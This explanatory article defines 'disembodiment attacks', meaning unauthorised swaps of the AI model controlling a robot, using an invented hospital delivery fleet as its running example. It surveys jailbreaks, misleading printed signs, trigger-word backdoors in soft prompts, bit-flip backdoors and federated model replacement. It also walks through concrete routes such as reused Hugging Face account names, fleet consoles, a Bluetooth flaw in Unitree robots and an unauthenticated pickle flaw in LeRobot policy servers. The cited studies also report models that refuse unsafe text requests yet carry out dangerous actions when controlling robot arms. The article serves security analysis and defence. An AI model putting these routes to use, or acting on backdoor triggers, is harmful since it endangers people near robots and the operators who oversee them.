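# Disembodiment attacks: replacing the AI model that controls a robot while its hardware stays the same

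## What is a disembodiment attack?

A disembodiment attack is the unauthorised replacement of the AI model that controls a physical device, such as a robot, while the device's hardware and outward identity stay the same. The robot keeps its arm, wheels, serial number and passwords, but different software now chooses its actions on behalf of a different person. The term is not established. Searches of preprint archives and the wider web found no paper that uses it, and when researchers discuss these attacks at all, they use broader terms such as "supply-chain compromise" and "model compromise".

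A disembodiment attack requires a robot whose behaviour comes mostly from a replaceable file, and such robots are fairly recent. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on robots, outlines the history. Early industrial arms repeated fixed trajectories. Later robots planned their movements using explicit mathematical models of their own joints and surroundings. The newest robots interpret instructions and choose actions using foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text, images and other data. Much of what such a robot does depends on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so replacing them changes how the robot behaves even though its hardware stays the same.

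### How a command passes through a robot

Suppose a nurse asks a delivery robot to fetch a box from a shelf. Microphones, cameras and joint sensors turn the request and the scene into data. The operating model takes in the data and selects an action. This term covers the AI model whose outputs decide what the device does, together with the settings that shape those outputs. The low-level controller, which is conventional software or a circuit, turns that action into motor currents. The motors move the arm, which changes the scene, and the sensors pick up the change. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe this as a closed loop in *Physical AI*. The loop has to be closed because, in one of their examples, a gripper can close without securing the cup, and only a new observation will reveal the miss.

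Operating models differ in how far down this chain they reach. Some language models only select from skills that engineers prepared in advance, such as "open the gripper" or "drive to ward 4". A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) includes direct generation of control commands in its definition of a VLA and excludes any system whose model only selects from ready-made skills. An attacker gains more from replacing a VLA because the substitute can output any movement that the controller below it will accept. A substitute for a skill-selecting model is limited to the prepared skills, although it can choose them badly.

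*When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes a VLA as a function that maps an observation o and an instruction l to an action a, a list of numbers standing for joint velocities or gripper commands. This can be written as a = π(o, l; θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. In Gong and colleagues' scheme, a control module K then combines the action with the robot's current state x to produce motor commands, c = K(a, x), and the hardware E carries them out, so the next state is E(x, c). A disembodiment attack replaces θ but leaves K and E unchanged. Both still work correctly, so a technician who tested the joints and motors would find nothing wrong.

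The controller's own calculations also offer little check, because they don't depend on why the arm should be in a particular position. A monograph also titled *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) explains the common case in which the model outputs a target position for each joint. A servo compares the target with the measured position and converts the error into a torque command, and the motor delivers as much of that torque as its limits allow.

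The model and the controller are not always this easy to separate. The same monograph describes Helix 02, a three-layer control system for humanoid robots from the company Figure. The top layer interprets scenes and language and passes goals to the middle layer, which combines them with images, touch and body sensing to set joint targets 200 times a second. The bottom layer tracks those targets 1,000 times a second and is also a learned network. It seems right to count all three layers as the operating model. An attacker who replaced only the top layer would still have the balance and dexterity that the lower two provide.

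The safety functions sit beside the chain. They are the emergency stop button, a bumper that cuts motor power on contact, and the safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on speed, force and position that apply whatever the operating model requests. International standards (ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066) set physical safety requirements for robots that work near people. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) points out that none of these standards addresses attacks that exploit how a language model interprets its inputs. For example, an arm can put the wrong medicine on the correct tray while staying within every limit on speed and force.

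### Where the model runs

The model that controls a robot sometimes runs inside it, but large models need powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which use a lot of power and are hard to fit into a mobile machine. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared several models on a 70-watt onboard computer and on nearby servers. The servers with high-end GPUs responded up to about three times faster, even with the network delay included. The paper also cites earlier work in which onboard computation cut a robot's operating time by up to about 45%.

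Many developers therefore use a policy server, a separate computer that runs the operating model and sends actions to the robot over a network. In the design of *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), the robot sends camera images, the instruction and its current state to the server, which returns a short run of future actions called a "chunk". The robot carries out these actions one by one, at a faster rate than the server replies, so that a slow reply does not stall the arm. One server can control several robots. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) mentions a system that serves about twenty from a single GPU.

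The model can also run in a remote cloud service. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-armed robots whose VLA is too demanding for the onboard hardware and runs on a cloud GPU. The model's computation alone takes 70 to 80 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond control cycle, and its commands go straight to the arm controllers. Google's Gemini Robotics splits the model, according to *Towards Agentic Robots*, with most of it in the cloud and a smaller decoder on the robot.

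An attacker who controls a policy server can replace the operating model without changing anything on the robot, so inspecting the robot alone would not reveal the replacement. Tools designed for engineering convenience also make the swap easy. In *Nautilus* (2026), a toolkit for robot learning, a remote model is a drop-in substitute for a local one. When the robot connects, the server sends it the names of the model and checkpoint (the saved set of weights) in use, so that the robot's software can check compatibility. This is useful in a laboratory, but the names are weak evidence of what is actually running, because whoever controls the server also controls the names it sends.

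### The four conditions

An event is a disembodiment attack when all of the following hold:

1. The device's body is unchanged.
2. The attacker has replaced the operating model, or altered it enough that its behaviour is now the attacker's.
3. Nobody entitled to approve the change approved it.
4. The device keeps its outward identity and its permissions.

A disembodiment attack leaves the robot's body unchanged, so the definition excludes counterfeit robots and tampering with parts. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026), a threat analysis of a ground robot that a language model helps to plan for, describes an adversary who fits a device between the sensors and the onboard computer to change the raw readings. This falls outside the definition because the adversary alters the hardware and not the model. A swapped storage card is harder to classify, because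 someone who opens the casing and inserts a card with different model weights has, strictly speaking, changed a part. It still makes sense to count this as a disembodiment attack, since the card matters only for the file it holds. "Body" here means the parts that sense, move and compute, and any chip that proves the machine's identity.

The definition requires a new or altered model, so it excludes attacks that draw bad behaviour out of the approved model, such as jailbreaks, and attacks that bypass the model to send commands to the motors. "Altered enough" is the least precise phrase in the definition. An operating model is seldom one file. Gong and colleagues count adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, among a model's parameters, and its settings include standing written instructions. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because editing one short text could redirect a robot,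 while rounding off billions of weights to save memory could change almost nothing about how it acts. A better test is whether the attacker now chooses what the robot does, even if the attacker lets it carry on as normal for a week. Some cases will still be arguable.

Replacing a robot's model is an attack only if nobody with the authority to approve the change has done so; an approved replacement is an update, even if the new model is bad. Gao and colleagues note that new weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not in itself activate them on any robot. Someone with authority can therefore refuse the change at two points or more, including before release and before activation. A change made by a technician who has a valid password but no permission to alter the model is as unapproved as one made by an outsider.

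Cloud services make it harder to decide whether a change of model was approved. The robot that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse depends on an outside company's language model, whose weights the robot's operator does not control. If that company put a new model behind the same network address, the robot might act differently even though its operator had not approved that particular change. Whether the company was entitled to make the change depends on the contract, so two technically identical changes could be an update in one case and an attack in the other.

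The last condition, that the robot keeps its identity and permissions, excludes stealing a robot and registering it under a new name, as well as tampering that makes the robot lose its credentials and access. Much of the danger comes from this condition, because attackers using their own robot would still have to gain access for it. The name "disembodiment" refers to the old model, which loses its body to the replacement. The name is slightly unfortunate because "disembodied AI" already means software that never had a body.

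### A hospital robot after the swap

In an invented example, a hospital group runs 5,000 delivery robots that carry medicines, linen and blood samples. Each has wheels, one arm and a VLA with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An attacker replaces the weights file on robot 2117.

The new model has to suit the old body. It must accept the same camera images and output the right number of joint commands, or the arm will jerk about or refuse to move. Even a matching set of numbers would not be enough, because a motion that one arm can perform may be out of another's reach. The attacker would probably start from a copy of the original model, or from one trained on a similar robot. Suppose that this has worked. In the morning:

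- Staff see the usual machine with the usual number painted on its side. It has the same voice and parks in the same corner.
- The readers on the ward doors detect the same radio tag, which is bolted inside the chassis.
- The lifts take floor requests from any device that presents a valid digital certificate. The robot's certificate sits in a different folder from the weights, and the attacker had no reason to touch it.
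- The fleet software shows the right serial number, location and battery level. It also shows a version label for the model, but this is only a line of text that the robot's own software sends, and the attacker has left the old text in place.

So the new model can open the medicine store and take the lift to the basement without anyone stealing a credential. The door and lift logs will correctly record that robot 2117 made the trip. These checks identify the robot, but the hospital has no way to check which model is controlling it. A nurse might notice that the robot hesitates in new places, but she would more likely assume an update caused it.

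### Where existing research would file it

Gong and colleagues sort 96 papers by where each risk first enters a robot system. Their "model compromise" category covers poisoned training data and malicious fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The closest fit for disembodiment attacks is their "supply-chain compromise" category, which covers tampered components that reach a robot through trusted distribution, update or integration channels. The studies they cite there cover narrower attacks, which hide backdoors in a model or an adapter or use a doctored software package to steal security credentials, and none of these attacks replaces a working robot's model outright.

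*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another survey, would put disembodiment attacks in two categories, depending on when the model is replaced. Of the twelve attack surfaces it lists, the one for models and supply chains covers attacks that first occur before deployment. Replacing the model on a policy server already in service would presumably fall under "middleware, network, and external services", one of the areas where the survey found the least research.

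Other work does not cover disembodiment attacks. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reviews jailbreaking, backdoors and prompt injection, the three types of attack it considers prevalent. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude compromise of the model's supply chain, which is reasonable for a robot whose model belongs to another company. This gap in the research does not indicate how likely the attack is. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers on an attack surface reflects how much attention researchers have given it, and that a heavily studied surface is not necessarily more dangerous in practice.

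## How does replacing the model differ from tricking, corrupting or bypassing it?

Suppose that robot 2117 collects a box of morphine from the hospital pharmacy and leaves it on the loading bay. An attacker could cause this by replacing the robot's operating model, but there are at least five other ways. The attacker could word a request so that the approved model ignores its safety training, or tape a misleading notice to a wall. Someone could have planted a hidden behaviour in the model before the hospital bought it. An intruder on the robot's internal network could send orders straight to the motors. Or the robot might be a similar machine with a copy of 2117's software and passwords. The security footage might look the same in all six cases, but the repairs would be very different.

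| Attack | What the attacker needs | What changes | How long it lasts | Which defence applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disembodiment attack | A way to alter the model's files or settings, or control of the policy server | The operating model | Until someone restores the approved model | Checks on which model is installed and running |
| Jailbreak | A way to speak or type to the robot | The input | Usually one conversation | Refusal training; filters on requests and plans |
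| Misleading text in the scene | A sign that the camera can see | The input | While the sign is in view | Filters that spot instructions in images |
| Backdoor | Influence over the training data or the training itself | The model, before anyone approves it | As long as the model is in use, with harm only when the trigger appears | Control of training data; tests for triggers; monitoring |
| Commands sent straight to the motors | Access to the robot's internal messages or controller | The commands | While the attacker has access | Authenticated messages; limits on movement |
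| Hardware replacement | Another device and a copy of the original's software identity | The body | Until someone finds the impostor | Keys locked in hardware; hardware fingerprints |

The safety envelope helps against most of these attacks if it sits between the attacker and the motors. It doesn't protect against an impostor robot, which may not have one.

### Tricking the approved model

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* points out that when the model controls a robot, the robot must also be able to execute the resulting commands.

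Text can mislead a model without any conversation. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed printed signs to mislead vehicles and drones whose models read both images and text. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software, but who can practise on the same model beforehand and roughly knows its task. They report success rates of up to 95.5% against a drone tracking a car, 81.8% against a driving system and 68.1% against a drone choosing where to land, although their results tables show maximums of 92.5% for tracking and 72.8% for landing.

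The team also tried the signs on a small real car with another vehicle in its way. In one case, the model's written reasoning included the risk of a collision but treated a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe to move. In a simulated landing without a sign, the drone chose the clear roof every time, so the bad behaviour depended on the sign. The signs did not change the model, so an investigator who examined the weights afterwards would find the approved ones, and the best evidence would be the camera recordings. After a disembodiment attack, the recordings might show an ordinary corridor, and the evidence would be in the model files.

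### What happens to the model's refusals

In the earlier formula, a = π(o, l; θ), the parameters θ make the model decline some dangerous instructions or keep the arm still. A jailbreaker has to find another input for which the same θ gives a harmful action. That input may fail on the next attempt or in a different room, and the developer may train the model to resist it. An attacker who replaces θ can use a plain instruction, or none at all, because the new model never learned to refuse.

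*HazardArena* (2026) shows how much refusal depends on training. It trained two versions of a VLA called π0 to control a real robot arm. The version trained only on permitted tasks completed 46.0% of them and 39.6% of the matched dangerous tasks. The version also trained to refuse completed 47.4% of the permitted tasks but only 0.4% of the dangerous ones. A little of that difference may reflect failures rather than refusals, since in long tasks the arm sometimes began a dangerous procedure and then dropped something. But both versions ran on the same kind of arm, so an attacker could undo the improvement by loading the version without refusal training. Someone with no harmful intent could have produced that version.

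The refusals an attacker removes may be weaker than a chatbot's behaviour suggests. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of text requests for instructions. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on how they issued commands. Giving the models controlling the robot a list of the objects did not increase refusals, so failure to recognise the objects cannot be the whole explanation. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot.

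The study used one wording per task and small samples, so its exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, an attacker would often not need a jailbreak or a new model to make a robot like these do something dangerous. Replacement matters more where the approved model has had refusal training for the robot it controls, as in *HazardArena*, or where the attacker wants the behaviour to continue after they leave. Replacing the model leaves in place any filter that runs separately from it, unless the attacker can replace that too.

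### Corrupting the model before anyone approves it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker does not need to touch the robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that poisoning a small fraction of the demonstrations in the training data can plant a backdoor in a VLA without harming its normal performance.

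*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor for robots that share one large language model on a server. The shared model writes the robots' task plans and stays fixed. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a short run of learned numbers placed before every instruction to adapt the shared model to a setting such as a kitchen or a warehouse. If F is the shared model, P the soft prompt and x the instruction, the plan is F(P, x). The attacker corrupts only P, either by supplying its training data or by interfering with the training.

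The researchers, at Binghamton University, trained the soft prompt so that ordinary instructions produced ordinary plans and instructions containing a trigger word produced a harmful plan. They also chose the triggers with an optimisation procedure, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident. With ten hand-picked triggers, unrelated words produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% with optimised ones.

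The change to the model was tiny. The soft prompt had 64 tokens, each a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the seven open models the team attacked. That makes about 262,000 numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model itself.

With a trigger present, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100% across the seven models. The team calculated it as the share of the three harmful steps (find knife, grab knife, cut hand) that appeared in the plans, so a plan that stopped after grabbing the knife would still score two-thirds. This partial credit makes little difference here, because even at 97.3%, at most about 8% of the plans could have lacked the final step. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4% to 100% on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared.

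On average, the attack did not make the models much worse at normal tasks either. The researchers ran plans from five of the models for six household tasks in a simulator, and every model's average success rate was slightly higher after the attack. For Llama-2-7B, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success rates on individual tasks rose or fell by large amounts, so the small average gains probably mean little. Still, a hospital that tried the compromised planner on everyday errands would have had no obvious reason to reject it.

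The team then put a compromised planner on a real robot, a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base. They asked it to "serve apple herical", where "herical" was the trigger. The robot placed a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. The team did not measure a success rate for this demonstration, and the percentages above are for written plans. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and Popular Science both give the trigger as "CF", whereas the paper's demonstration used "herical". Both also describe PROTEA, a defence from the same university. It uses a language model to check each step of a plan.

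Listening for odd words would not catch every backdoor trigger. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the trigger is a learned offset added to the robot's reading of its own starting joint position, and the model receives this false reading at every step.

A backdoor and a disembodiment attack can involve the same file, but they differ in how it gets onto the robot. In *MuTRAP*, the robot's owner installs the corrupted soft prompt, believing it is sound. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget that this is plausible because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. If the hospital's supplier signed such a file, it would pass a signature check. If an attacker copied the same file onto robot 2117 without approval, that would be a disembodiment attack, and a check against the list of approved files would catch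 it.

### Going around the model

An attacker who can send commands to the motors doesn't need to influence the model. The model may keep producing sensible actions while the arm follows the attacker's commands. Gong and colleagues call this "middleware compromise", after the software that passes messages between a robot's parts, and treat it as a separate category from attacks on the model. The usual example of middleware is the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose original version sent messages as plain text. Its successor, ROS 2, offers encryption, authentication and access control.

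Some attacks act between the model and the motors. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers corrupted only the text that one part of a robot's software passed to another. The robot got worse at handling objects, even though the camera images and the user's instruction stayed the same. Because the model and its stored settings were unchanged, this would count as bypassing or misleading the model, even though the attack took place inside the robot's software.

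Someone can also control a robot remotely through an official account without changing the robot's software. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller and found that the manufacturer's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 of the machines. He could open their live camera feeds. The flaw was in how the servers checked ownership, so checking the software on each vacuum would not have revealed it.

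An attacker who controls a robot directly has to decide each movement or write a program that does. Commanding an arm to repeat a fixed motion is easy, but picking up an unfamiliar box requires camera images and a way to interpret them. A replacement model interprets the images and chooses the movements on the robot, so one attacker could in principle give many robots different tasks without steering any of them.

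The defences against these attacks overlap more than the attacks themselves do. For a compromised controller, *From bits to atoms* (2026) recommends signed firmware, startup checks, remote attestation (signed evidence of what software a device has loaded), limits on commands and hardware interlocks. Several of these could also help against a replaced model, but only if they cover the weights and settings as well as the controller's code.

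### Replacing the body and keeping the software identity

The reverse of a disembodiment attack keeps the software identity and changes the hardware. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2021) examines this threat for small, cheap computers. In its scenario, an attacker replaces a legitimate device with a malicious one that has the same software identifiers. Names and certificates stored in software don't reveal the swap, because the attacker can copy them.

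The researchers responded by measuring the hardware. No two chips are made exactly alike, and slight differences in the timing of their components affect how they run the same task. The researchers recorded these differences on 25 Raspberry Pi computers of two models and trained a classifier to tell the machines apart. On average, it attributed 91.9% of a machine's measurements correctly. It did so for more than half of the measurements from every machine, so a majority rule identified all 25.

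This method would be a good way to catch a fake robot 2117, but it would be little use against a disembodiment attack. The attack leaves the real 2117's computer in place, and its chips have the same flaws whichever model they run. The method also assumes that the device's legitimate administrator still controls it well enough to run the test.

"Embodiment integrity" is a related idea with a confusingly similar name. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) starts from the fact that engineers now build many robots from interchangeable parts. An attacker who takes over one part can endanger the whole body. A wheeled robot with a disabled arm cannot collect objects but can still drive safely, whereas tampering with a humanoid's gyroscope could make it fall over.

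Giaretta and Loutfi argue that a robot's software should represent how much disruption the robot can tolerate and what it can do in response. For example, if an attacker made one wheel spin too fast, the robot might speed up the opposite wheel to keep a straight course. The paper is conceptual, and its examples are hypothetical and untested. The proposal protects against malfunctioning parts, whereas a disembodiment attack replaces the model and leaves every part working.

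### "Model replacement" in federated learning

A search for work on disembodiment attacks will soon turn up "model replacement", a term that has had a different meaning in federated learning since at least 2018. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their private data. Each device trains a copy and sends back the changes, and a central server averages them. If G is the shared model, Lᵢ is participant i's trained copy, n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate set by the server, the new shared model is G + (η/n) Σ(Lᵢ − G), summed over the participants chosen for that round.

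In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that a single participant can dominate this average. Near the end of training, the honest changes are small and roughly cancel out. A participant who wants the shared model to become X can then submit G + (n/η)(X − G), and the server's averaging shrinks the exaggerated change back to the intended size. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the attacker's hidden task, whereas poisoning the training data alone required 400. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still uses the term in this sense, but rates the attack as less realistic in practical systems.

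This puts a backdoor in the model, which the server then distributes as usual. If the 5,000 hospital robots learned together this way, one compromised robot might corrupt the model on all the others. This would not be a disembodiment attack, because the hospital would have approved the update, but it might do just as much damage.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker installs a small add-on (a corrupted soft prompt or adapter) on robot 2117 and leaves the 14 GB weights file unchanged. This counts as a disembodiment attack if the add-on lets the attacker choose what the robot does, even if only when a trigger appears. A check of the weights file alone would miss the add-on.

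A system prompt is the text that engineers place ahead of every request. It is part of the operating model, so an attacker who rewrites the stored copy to redirect the robot has carried out a disembodiment attack without changing the model's weights. A visitor who speaks the same words aloud has only supplied an input. A useful test is whether the text is still there for the next user. This test is harder to apply to robots that save notes about past conversations, because a visitor's remark could end up in a file that the model rereads every day. It seems better to call that a trick, since the approved software stored the remark as its designers intended, but it could have much the same effect as rewriting the system prompt.

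An attacker could alter the robot's model by flipping a few of the about 112 billion bits in its weights. Flipping bits at random might do nothing or might make the arm useless, and either would be sabotage because the attacker has not gained control. Flipping carefully chosen bits can do more, and Rakin also co-wrote a 2020 paper on planting backdoors in neural networks this way. If the change gives the attacker control, it meets the definition of a disembodiment attack, however few bits it involves. The change may also be short-lived, because bits flipped in working memory are restored when the robot reloads its weights. The file on the disk would look correct throughout.

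An attacker might roll a robot back to last year's model because that model has a known fault. The hospital once approved it, and the model's signature is still valid. But that approval does not cover reinstalling it now, so an unauthorised rollback is a disembodiment attack. Signatures alone cannot prevent this, so a robot also needs a record of which versions are too old.

A cloud provider might silently serve a different model from the one a hospital approved to control its robots. If an intruder makes the swap on the provider's servers, it is clearly a disembodiment attack. If the provider makes it deliberately, whether it counts as an attack depends on the contract. If one of the provider's employees loads the wrong model by mistake, most people would hesitate to call it an attack, but the hospital would still have an unapproved model moving its robots and would need the same check to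 find out.

*A vendor's unwanted update.* A manufacturer may release a model that is slower, or that no longer does something the hospital relied on. This is an update if the hospital has agreed to let the manufacturer make such changes. If the hospital has kept the right to refuse them and the manufacturer installs one anyway, the change meets the four conditions for an attack, with the manufacturer as the attacker.

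An owner who has the right to change his robot's model is not attacking the robot when he installs his own, even if the manufacturer objects. Leases, warranties and safety rules may limit that right, and who should have the final say is partly a legal question. The robot's hardware cannot settle it, because a lock that accepts only models signed by the manufacturer will block the owner's model as well as an attacker's.

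## By what routes could an attacker replace the model?

The model on robot 2117 is a 14 GB file. The manufacturer trained it, perhaps starting from a model in a public repository, and packaged it with the robot's other software. An update service delivered it to the hospital, where someone at a fleet console installed it on 5,000 robots. In other designs, the file stays on a policy server or in a cloud service. Each step depends on a name, a password or a network connection, and an attacker who controls one of these may be able to substitute a different model.

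| Route | Access the attacker needs | Robots within reach | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Control of the account that publishes the model, or of its name | Every robot that downloads the model by name | The new model stays, and a restart may even fetch it |
| Build and update service | The manufacturer's training or release systems | Potentially every customer's robots | The new model stays |
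| Fleet console | A login that can install models | All 5,000 | The new model stays, and the console may reinstall it after a repair |
| The robot's own storage | Administrator access to the robot, by cable or by radio | One, unless the attack spreads | Changed files stay; changes in working memory disappear |
| Policy server | Control of the server, or of the setting that holds its address | The robots that share the server | Depends on whether the attacker changed the server's stored files or the robot's settings |
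| Cloud service | The provider's systems, or the hospital's account there | Every robot that uses the affected model or account | Restarting the robot makes no difference |

### The public repository

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where developers publish models, and maintains LeRobot, an open-source toolkit for training robot models and running them on real machines. To start a robot with LeRobot, the operator runs a command with either a file location or a model's name on the Hub, which consists of an account name and a model name. Hugging Face's guide *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* lists the command's common options, and none of them takes a signature, a file fingerprint or a fixed version. LeRobot may have other options that do, but someone who copies the guide's examples is relying on the name alone.

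An attacker could replace a model by taking over the account name it was published under. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, somebody else could register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered some models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded their own files and got the cloud services to run them. This was a test, and the models they replaced were not controlling robots.

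The repository could have blocked the reuse of deleted names, and users could have requested an exact version. If they had specified that version by an identifier computed from the contents of its files, an upload from someone who had taken over the name would not have matched, and the download would have failed.

An attacker who has the publisher's password can replace the model without taking over an abandoned name, and a credential stored on a robot may be nearly as useful. In one of LeRobot's modes, the robot records continuously and uploads the recordings to the Hub, which requires a credential with write permission. In Hugging Face's example, the recordings and the robot's model belong to the same account. If the credential covers the whole account, someone who steals it from one robot could change the model that all the others download. A credential limited to the recordings would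 prevent this.

A change in the repository does not affect a robot that already has its own copy of the model until the robot downloads the model again. A scheduled update, a repair or a restart could trigger that download, so restarting a robot to fix a fault could install the attacker's model. Robots in the same fleet might also download it on different days, which would make the cause harder to trace.

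### The build and update service

Manufacturers retrain their models, so a robot's weights may change many times over its life. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes one such cycle. A person watches the robot work, takes over when it makes a mistake and records the correction, and the developer uses the corrections to train the next version. LeRobot can send the training job to rented cloud machines and publish the finished model to the Hub automatically. The command that does this doesn't require anyone to compare the published model with the one that came out of training.

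An attacker inside the build system could interfere before or after the manufacturer approves the model. Poisoning the training data would corrupt the model before the manufacturer tests and approves it, which is the backdoor case. If the attacker instead swapped the finished weights between approval and delivery, the hospital would receive a model that nobody had approved. This is a disembodiment attack even though the hospital installs the file willingly. A signature check would not detect the swap if the manufacturer signed the file afterward.

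This route has the widest reach, because the same release may go to many hospitals. But sending 14 GB to each of 5,000 robots would mean transferring 70 TB, which network staff might question unless they were expecting an update. Smaller parts of the operating model are much easier to overlook. A soft prompt the size of the one that Al Nahian and colleagues corrupted would take about half a megabyte at two bytes per number, or 2.6 GB for the whole fleet.

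The update may also contain the program that loads the weights and passes the model's outputs to the arm. LeRobot accepts new types of robot and model as separate packages. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, explains that LeRobot finds the company's installed package automatically. Extensible software is often built this way, but a malicious package could load weights other than those in the approved file, and someone who checked only that file would find nothing wrong.

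### The fleet console

The hospital's technicians update its 5,000 robots by choosing a model on a fleet console, which then sends it to the robots. An attacker therefore needs only one login with permission to install models, or a flaw that lets an ordinary login do so. This is probably the easiest route against a single organisation, because the attacker can use the hospital's own distribution system instead of breaking into individual robots.

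Lichtenberg's report on robot vacuums shows that one mistake in a central service can affect many robots. No model changed in that case, but the same mistake about ownership in a hospital console could let a stranger install software across the fleet.

Consoles of this kind often keep a record of what each robot should be running and correct any robot that differs. Suppose an attacker has changed this record, and a hospital technician notices robot 2117 behaving oddly and restores the approved weights by hand. The console will detect that 2117 no longer matches the record and reinstall the attacker's model that night. To prevent this, the technician has to repair the record before restoring the weights.

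An attacker who cannot reach the console might use the laptop that a service engineer connects to the robots. The Stuxnet malware reached industrial controllers in a similar way, through the computers that engineers used to program them. The laptop connects to fewer robots than the console does, but it may give more complete access to each one.

### The robot's own storage

An attacker with physical access to a robot could open a panel and replace the model through a service port or by swapping a storage card. At ten minutes per robot, doing this to a fleet of 5,000 would take more than 800 hours, and someone would probably notice. Physical access is more practical for attacking one chosen robot, such as one that serves a pharmacy.

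An attacker who can reach a robot by radio may not need to touch it. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. The flaw affected several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots all shared the same secret key, and the service did not check the text it received before using it, so someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of a robot's computer. Makris and Finisterre warned that a compromised robot could then compromise other vulnerable robots nearby.

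Unitree replied publicly later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. The researchers had demonstrated control of the computer but had not replaced the model that moved the robot. An attacker with that much control could have overwritten the model's files, but sending 14 GB over Bluetooth at one megabit per second would take about 31 hours. An attacker would have to fetch the weights over another connection or change something smaller, such as the written instructions or the address of the policy server. An inspection after such an attack should therefore cover the robot's settings as well as its large files.

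*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reported ten flaws in the wireless setup, internal software and outside connections of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. One let an attacker bypass the language model's safety rules by switching languages. Most of the others were common security failures. The robot used fixed keys and a fixed password for remote login, some of its connections did not properly verify the server, and it did not restrict access to its firmware (the basic software that starts and runs the hardware). The study found ways to hijack the robot and send it commands. As with UniPwn, an attacker could then have replaced a model, but the study did not demonstrate this.

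Firmware runs before the operating model and can determine which file the robot loads. If a robot accepts unsigned firmware, an attacker with access to the update mechanism can install a version that restores the attacker's model at every start. Copying the approved weights onto the robot would then work only until the next restart. By contrast, a restart removes changes confined to working memory, along with much of the evidence of them.

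### The link to a policy server

A policy server runs the model on a separate machine, so the attacker no longer has to get a 14 GB model onto the robot. The robot can keep moving while it waits for the server's replies, and Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* reports that tasks then finish about twice as fast as when the robot stops to wait.

In LeRobot, the robot's software specifies which model the policy server loads. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* states that the server starts without a model. When the robot's software first connects, it sends the server the model type, the location of the weights and the number of actions to return at a time. The guide doesn't describe the server checking who is making the request. OpenTau, another toolkit for robot models, puts the location of the weights in the server's own configuration, so whoever administers the server chooses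 the model.

OpenTau's design gives a stranger on the network fewer ways to influence the choice of model, but it does not help the robot verify which model was chosen. Under either design, the robot receives only actions, such as lists of joint positions, which do not reveal the model that produced them.

The guide's examples run the LeRobot server at an address that only programs on the same computer can reach, which is safe enough for testing on one machine. The lack of a login becomes a problem when the operator moves the server to a separate computer, as the guide also allows, and opens it to the network.

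In April 2026, the vulnerability known as CVE-2026-25874 made an exposed LeRobot server a much more serious risk. NVD, the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities, describes what was missing from the connection between server and robot:

- Neither side authenticated the other, so a stranger could send messages.
- The connection had no encryption.
- The software unpacked incoming messages with pickle, a Python data format that can carry commands and run them during unpacking.

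Together, these omissions let anyone who could reach the server over the network run programs on it without a password. The robot's side of the connection had the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists nine affected releases, from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1, and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

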